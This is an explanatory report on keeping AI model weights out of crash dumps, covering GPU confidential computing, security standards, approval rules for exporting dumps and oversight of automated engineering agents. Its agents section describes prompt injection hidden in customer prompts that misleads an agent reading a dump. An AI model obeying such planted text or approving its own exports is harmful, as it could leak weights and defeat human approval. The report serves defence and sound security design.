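Google runs a similar service for phones, Private AI Compute. Outside auditors have examined its crash dumps, so the public record on dumps is more detailed than it is for Apple's service. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists core dumps, logs and monitoring data among the channels that could leak users' data, and says that nothing may leave through them unless a rule allows it.

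*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is the security company NCC Group's review of the system for Google. Google had disabled core dumps in the three production programs that it says handle raw user data, including the one that runs the model. The auditors lacked permission to test this themselves, so Google's staff crashed each program while sharing a screen, and none produced a core dump.

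The auditors found two other channels. Google's crash investigation tool still showed each program's standard error output, where programs print error messages. The second channel was a "remote core dump" option, enabled by two settings in the model server's configuration. Google said this option collects information about the crash without exposing memory contents. The auditors had to rely on Google's tools and statements for much of this.

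The remote option would be the more worrying of the two for an operator with secret weights, because it applied to the program that holds the model. An operator can safely say that core dumps are off only if every mechanism that can write one is disabled. After a test crash, operators should therefore check for dumps at remote destinations as well as on the local disk.

Google answered the concern about error output by describing how it redacts logs. Its systems mark all processing of user data and pass the mark along with each request from one program to the next. When a logging tool detects the mark, it keeps only text written in the source code and removes everything the program filled in while running. This works better than searching for known secrets because it removes unexpected data by default.

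Google concedes that a programmer could deliberately bypass the redaction, someone could change the configuration, or the redaction could have a bug. It relies on code review, audits and automated tests to catch these problems.

Deployed systems often leave error output uncontrolled. According to Google's documentation for Encrypted Zone, a toolkit in developer preview, the current version does not control what programs write to their standard output and error streams. In the production release, Google plans to either disable these streams or require a visible emergency procedure for reading them.

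### What GPU confidential computing blocks, and what it leaves open

Many operators cannot build their own server hardware and software as Apple did. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs offer a ready-made alternative called confidential computing, which extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this mode restricts debugging by turning off JTAG, a hardware connection engineers use to examine chips. It also limits the management computer on the server's motherboard, which normally has deep access to every component, to anonymous data about the card's health.

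The GPU also disables its performance counters, which record hardware events while a program runs, because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Developers need the counters to make programs faster, so NVIDIA offers a developer mode, CC-DevTools, which re-enables the counters but keeps the encryption between processor and GPU.

A remote computer can check which mode a GPU is in through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about itself and its software. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in developer mode reports that mode and fails attestation. The notes also explain that in full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until somebody marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. They warn that a GPU in developer mode gets this mark automatically, so a server that skips attestation will still run. The service that hands out the key to the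 encrypted weights therefore has to refuse GPUs in developer mode itself.

NCC Group (2025) found a similar problem in Google's Confidential Space, a service that runs containers in protected virtual machines. It warned that if an access policy leaves out one check, a program on the debugging version of the system could get access meant for production. Google documents the required check, but NCC Group thought readers might not see why it matters.

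NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about which software tools work in confidential mode. Release notes for the earlier 550 driver series list the Nsight Systems trace of GPU calls and "GPU Crash Dump" as supported, and debugging with CUDA-GDB as unsupported. A later operations guide says that confidential mode blocks tools such as Nsight Systems. The *Known Issues* list for Nsight Compute says the profiler doesn't work in any confidential mode, which as worded would include developer mode. The differences may reflect changes between versions, so an operator should test each tool on the exact driver it uses.

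Support for crash dumps deserves the most attention. This probably means ordinary GPU core dumps, and nothing in the release notes suggests that these dumps leave out global memory by default. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wanted the hardware to disable memory dumps during computation for this reason.

Such a dump doesn't break the isolation from the host, because the driver runs inside the protected virtual machine and writes the file there. But like any dump made there, the file contains the weights unencrypted. The host's administrator still can't read it if it is stored on a disk that the virtual machine encrypts with its own key. If it is written to an ordinary shared disk, or a collector inside the virtual machine uploads it, software inside the protected area has itself sent the weights out.

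NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* gives guidance for running one company's model on another company's servers. It makes the model's supplier responsible for choosing which events the program reports and for keeping secrets out of debug traces. The server operator needs to know about health, capacity and failures, but doesn't need the weights. In an emergency the operator may restart, move or replace the program, but gets no keys and no way to log in.

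If an emergency change alters any component that attestation measures, the key service stops releasing production keys until someone has reviewed and approved the new version. A supplier could probably also use this rule against dumps, though NVIDIA doesn't suggest it. If the measured configuration includes the settings that switch off dumps, a server restarted with full dumps turned on can't decrypt the weights. The rule would not detect code that changes the settings while the server is running.

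## Published standards and rules on who may export a dump

Capture settings and hardware can keep weights out of most dumps, but engineers will still occasionally ask to move a file that contains some. Published security standards offer little direct guidance on these requests. Two recent drafts on protecting AI data centres contain no rule about dumps, and the older checklists that mention dumps cover ordinary servers, not GPUs. Operators have to work out how the general rules apply to dumps and write the missing rules themselves.

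### What the standards imply for a dump

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about thirty experts and defines five security levels. A system at level 1 should keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 should keep out most professional hackers who look for easy targets. Level 3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. RAND lists minimum measures for each level as guidance rather than as compliance requirements.

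Even level 2 rules out copying a full GPU core dump to an engineer's workstation, because a company at that level keeps weights only on servers and monitors copies of them across its network. The rule helps only if someone recognises the dump as a copy of the weights. A forgotten dump is the kind of less secure copy that RAND warns can let thieves take the weights from an otherwise thorough system.

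In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimates that most leading AI companies are finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. She stresses that the companies don't publish this. If she is right, most of them should already have a rule that forbids the workstation copy, even if their debugging procedures don't mention it.

RAND's overview of its security levels is clearest about debugging at level 5. A company at that level puts security above availability, and would refuse to connect an outside device to its isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. But RAND exempts weights in production use from that isolation, and considers level 5 out of reach for now. Its strictest debugging rule therefore suits stored weights better than hosts that answer customers' requests.

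Thiergart and colleagues drafted a standard for level 5, version 0.1 of March 2026. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is to let US companies activate that level within three to six months of deciding to. The draft contains nothing on dumps, debugging or diagnostic files. This omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a fuller version is due to follow. A web edition marked as updated on 4 June 2026 has the same text on preventing theft of the weights.

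The draft also leaves out many inference hosts, because its network has no outside connections and customers could not reach a server inside it over the internet. Its main use case is a company whose models do AI research internally. On such a network, a dump too large for the weight enclave's bandwidth cap would have to travel on an encrypted drive "with appropriate physical safeguards". Thiergart and colleagues wrote this mainly for transfers between enclaves, but the wording would also fit a 576 GB set of dumps. Encryption protects the data if the drive is lost but not from a recipient who holds the key, so somebody still has to decide who may receive a dump.

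The US standards agency NIST has its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. It too contains nothing on dumps. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to sort raw data, intermediate data and AI models by how much protection each needs. A dump can contain a model but doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. They say that high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways, but they don't suggest a figure. They conclude that AI data centres have no established security standards.

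Older hardening rules are much more definite. The US Defense Department's configuration guides for Red Hat systems and the benchmarks of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, tell administrators to set the core dump size limit to zero and to stop systemd from storing dumps. The Defense Department's guides also require kernel crash dumps to be disabled unless the organisation documents a need for them. The reasoning is that a core dump may hold sensitive data and is mostly of interest to developers. None of these settings affects GPU core dumps, which NVIDIA's driver writes itself, so a host can pass every core dump check and still write out its model.

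Google and Apple have published rules about debugging, but mostly to protect users' data. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic comes closest to such rules for weights, describing protected environments in which breakpoints, traces and performance counters do not work. Anthropic's security report does not specify whether the exceptions to its controls include dumps. RAND noted in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety frameworks had not yet set out concrete security measures. If a framework names only the attackers to resist, whoever runs the debugging tools decides how to handle dumps.

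### Who may ask and who approves

An export rule has to fill this gap. The table shows how each part of such a rule applies to the adversaries described earlier. The entries are based on reasoning, because nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

| Part of the rule | Insider acting alone | Intruder on an inference host | Intruder where dumps are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named requester and stated purpose | Leaves a record | No effect | No effect |
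| Two approvers | Needs an accomplice | No effect unless the network blocks unapproved files | Must control a second account to get more dumps |
| Automatic checks | Catch plain weights, not disguised ones | Same | Keep most weights out of the store |
| Storage inside the protected zone | Has to get the file out again | Little effect | Has to break into the zone first |
| Short retention | Fewer files within reach | No effect | Fewer slices to collect |
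| Log of exports and openings | Helps to identify the person | Shows transfers without approval | Shows which files are lost |
| Emergency route with an expiry time | Closes a standing loophole | Same | Little effect |
| Supervised access for vendors | No effect | No effect | No vendor store to attack |

The engineer investigating the fault should make the export request. The request should identify the crash, the tool and settings that produced the file, the file's size and destination, and what the engineer needs to learn from it. This last item deserves the most attention. If the engineer only needs to know which routine failed, a few lines of text are enough and the file can stay where it is.

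Thiergart and colleagues provide a model for approving exports. They require two people for privileged operations on protected models, and for operations on weights one of the two must be a custodian with the highest clearance. Each company decides which operations count as privileged, so it has to include exporting a model server's memory. The second approver should not come from the requester's own team, because a colleague who has spent the night on the same outage will probably say yes. The NIST control on which the draft is based also recommends rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

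Requiring two approvers would not necessarily have helped Microsoft in 2021, because its rules at the time did not forbid moving a dump out of the isolated network, and approvers who followed them would have had no grounds to refuse. An approval rule therefore has to state the grounds for refusal. A sensible default is to refuse any file that may contain weights, unless the custodian has seen evidence that the question cannot be answered with text, a reduced dump or a dump made with random weights.

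An intruder on a host will not ask for approval to export a dump, so approval matters only if the network blocks files that lack it. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes such a system. It counts "diagnostic outputs" as sensitive model information and debuggers as a way out of the protected zone. Each approval covers one release and specifies its requester, destination and quantity, and the last gateway checks the approval before anything leaves. The proposal is by one independent author and has no official standing.

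If an approval names only the ticket, an engineer approved to send a 30 MB reduced dump could use the same ticket number to send the 72 GB full dump from the same crash. If the approval contains a hash of the approved file, the gateway will reject the full dump. The approval should also work only once, or a script could send the approved file every hour to a different machine.

Das also notes that an attacker may be able to reset the running total of data that has left the machine. If the operator keeps the total in an ordinary virtual machine, anyone who can restore that morning's snapshot regains the day's allowance. The total therefore belongs in storage that an administrator cannot roll back. Das adds that a software gateway can apply the whole scheme, but it can't block other routes out of the machine as firmly as hardware can.

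### Which checks run, and where the file may go

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe a thorough checking procedure, but only for incoming data. External data would wait in a staging area while software looks for content that could be used to attack a model. A person would review any file that the software flags, fails to process or cannot decide on. An operator could run the same procedure on outgoing dumps. Each dump would wait inside the zone while software reads the driver's count of global memory written, compares the dump's size with what the settings should produce, unpacks compressed files, and scans for weights and passwords.

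If a check crashes or times out, the dump should stay in the staging area. Very large or damaged files tend to make scanners fail, and a rule that releases anything the scanner didn't flag would release them. A clean scan shouldn't be enough by itself either. According to Microsoft's first account of the incident, its scanners ran and missed the key. The approver also needs the recorded capture settings, so that one missed detection isn't enough to release a dump.

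Dumps should go by default to an analysis machine inside the same zone. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes them hard to analyze there, a problem it does not discuss. Inside weight enclaves, it forbids interactive coding environments and allows only tested and signed software. A full dump is too big to leave the enclave over the network, but an engineer inside may not write a script to read it. A signed debugger with a fixed set of commands might be acceptable, though it is unclear whether it would count as an interactive environment. OpenAI's engineers found their two database faults with a custom script, and under this rule each new version would need to be tested and signed before use.

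A file that has to leave should go to a named server on a short list. The list should exclude workstations and debugging environments on the ordinary office network, like Microsoft's. Guo and Tomlinson describe data transfer nodes, special machines that move data between a data centre's storage and the outside, and consider monitoring and logging on these nodes essential. If diagnostic files can leave only through these nodes, an operator can enforce the list in one place.

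The Volkswagen leak came through a forgotten debugging address and would have bypassed every approval step. Only a network rule that blocks all other routes would have stopped it. The rule also has to cover the small management computer on each server's motherboard. Guo and Tomlinson note that this computer runs independently of the server's operating system and on its own network, where traffic might never pass through the data transfer nodes.

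### How long to keep dumps and logs

A store that holds only a few days of dumps is much less useful to a thief. Take a model split over eight GPUs, and suppose that one GPU a day, chosen at random, writes a full dump to shared storage. A thief who wants the complete model needs at least one dump from each position. On average that takes

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22 dumps,

or about three weeks. If the operator deletes each file after seven days, the store never holds more than seven, so someone who copies everything in one night cannot get all eight slices. If it keeps files for 90 days, the chance that a slice is missing is below 1 in 10,000.

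Short retention helps much less when one fault hits all eight GPUs, because the complete model then arrives in one batch. It also does not stop a thief who keeps access to the dump store for a month and copies each file as it appears. In the Okta incident, the intruder had access for almost three weeks. Still, a deletion date causes little trouble if an engineer with an open case can extend it for one named file.

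Operators should keep export logs far longer than dumps. By the time Microsoft discovered the Storm-0558 theft, it no longer had the logs that might have shown a key being taken. At a thousand exports a day, 1 KB records take up 365 MB a year, so an operator can keep ten years of them in less than 4 GB.

The log should record every time somebody opens or copies a file as the same type of event, whichever program they use, so that nobody overlooks downloads as Okta's staff did. It should be stored where the people who handle dumps cannot edit it. At level 4, RAND expects hardware to protect the monitoring logs.

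The NIST control on preventing data theft, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, covers both accidental and deliberate leaks and requires regular tests. An operator could test its controls on dumps by crashing a server that runs a worthless model, trying to get the file out by every route an engineer might use, and checking whether the log shows each attempt.

### Emergencies and vendors

RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" access, which a few people hold for emergencies or legal duties. This access bypasses many defences at once, and some holders have little technical training. An emergency route for exporting dumps has the same weakness, because an attacker who can cause an outage can trigger its use.

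Under NIST's general control on two-person approval, organisations should consider the risk of delay when public and environmental safety requires an immediate response. An outage of a chat service rarely requires one for that reason. In most emergencies the operator can let more engineers examine the dump inside the zone, which speeds up the repair without moving the file. If a file has to leave, the rule can shorten the wait but should still require the second approver, the log entry and the expiry time.

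This requires someone to be available at all hours. Keeping two custodians on site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or between eight and nine people on 40-hour weeks. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted the number of people with authorised access to weights cut to the low tens, and this rota would fit within that limit. A company with a small security team could let custodians approve exports from home if it accepts the risk that an attacker takes over a home device.

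Vendors need a separate rule because their staff and computers are outside the operator's control. RAND lists vendors with access to sensitive data as a separate route of attack, and cites an earlier breach of Okta, in 2022, through a supplier with access to its systems. A dump sent to a vendor could therefore also reach the vendor's contractor. Thiergart and colleagues require the security terms in suppliers' contracts to cover the suppliers' subcontractors. A support contract could do the same for dumps, set a deletion date, and give the operator the right to see the download log.

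Letting a vendor examine the dump under supervision is safer than exporting it. In the SL5 draft, a vendor's engineer may enter the protected area only with a continuous escort who has the highest clearance, and the company logs everything the engineer does. An engineer on site or an outside specialist in a supervised remote session can take away hardly any weights but may learn how the model works. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five security levels to the design knowledge behind AI systems and notes that some of it can leak to someone watching a screen. An operator whose GPU routines are valuable should show the vendor only the faulty routine.

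### Automated engineering agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents investigate crashes, but the published documents only partly cover them. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders because they act autonomously. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures specific to misaligned models for later versions of their draft. An agent could not qualify as a custodian under the draft's staff rules, because they call for background disclosure forms, interviews with references and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months, none of which makes sense for software.

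An export rule should state what an agent may do. The agent could file a request under its own identity, with a named engineer answerable for it. If it used the engineer's account, the log would attribute the request to the engineer, who may not have known about it. An agent should never approve a request. Approval by a second agent would be no safer than self-approval if both run the same model, because an error or a planted instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

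Planted instructions are a realistic problem with dumps because a core dump of a model server copies customers' prompts from host memory. Guo and Tomlinson describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text so that a model follows them instead of its original instructions. A customer could send such text in an ordinary request, and it would do nothing until the server crashed and an agent read the dump. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data screened before a model reads it, but admit that current detection is inadequate against skilled attackers. It is safer to let the agent that reads dumps send out only a short report in a fixed format.

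Agents can also make far more requests than people. An agent that asks for a 1 MB extract every minute requests 1.4 GB a day, which exceeds the 1 GB fleet budget considered earlier even though no single request looks unusual. The automatic checks should add up requests by agent and by the engineer responsible, so that an engineer who runs twenty agents doesn't get twenty allowances.

### The case against strict rules

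The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about measures like these. Some considered limits on output from systems with access to weights an extremely useful defence that barely affects legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The measures expected to harm productivity and company culture most were also the most controversial. RAND gives no data that would settle the disagreement, and the downsides of a rule on dumps are just as uncertain.

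The strongest objection to strict rules is that they slow down repairs. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If 24 failures a day each led to an export request, and each request took two approvers ten minutes each, approvals would take eight hours of staff time a day. But most faults should need no export. If one in fifty does, approvers would get about one request every two days. That share is a guess, though You's examples suggest that engineers can answer many questions with reduced dumps. An operator can measure its own share within a month.

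Some repairs would take longer if the dump had to stay inside the zone. A defective chip can return wrong results without reporting a fault, and finding the cause may require the actual values in memory. Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware screening, software checks and redundant data against this problem. An operator who can identify the bad chip can replace it without explaining the fault, so nothing has to leave the zone. A software bug that corrupts a few values in one model is harder to fix, and keeping the dump inside may add days of work. In some cases a company will reasonably decide to take the risk and export the dump.

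Staff may also work around the rule. An engineer who cannot export a dump might load the real weights on a test machine with weaker security and reproduce the crash there, which moves the whole model instead of one GPU's share. Others might rename a dump as a log or leave full dumps switched on permanently to have one ready. These workarounds are worse than a looser rule that people follow, because the operator no longer knows where the files are.

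Stricter punishment is unlikely to stop engineers from avoiding the approved route, so that route has to be the quickest one. Text reports under a fixed size can be exported automatically, with a log entry and no approver, and the analysis machine inside the zone should have the symbols and debugger installed before the first crash. The operator can then track the median wait for a decision and the share of exports that use the emergency route. If a third of exports are emergencies, engineers are probably avoiding the ordinary route, and it needs to become faster.
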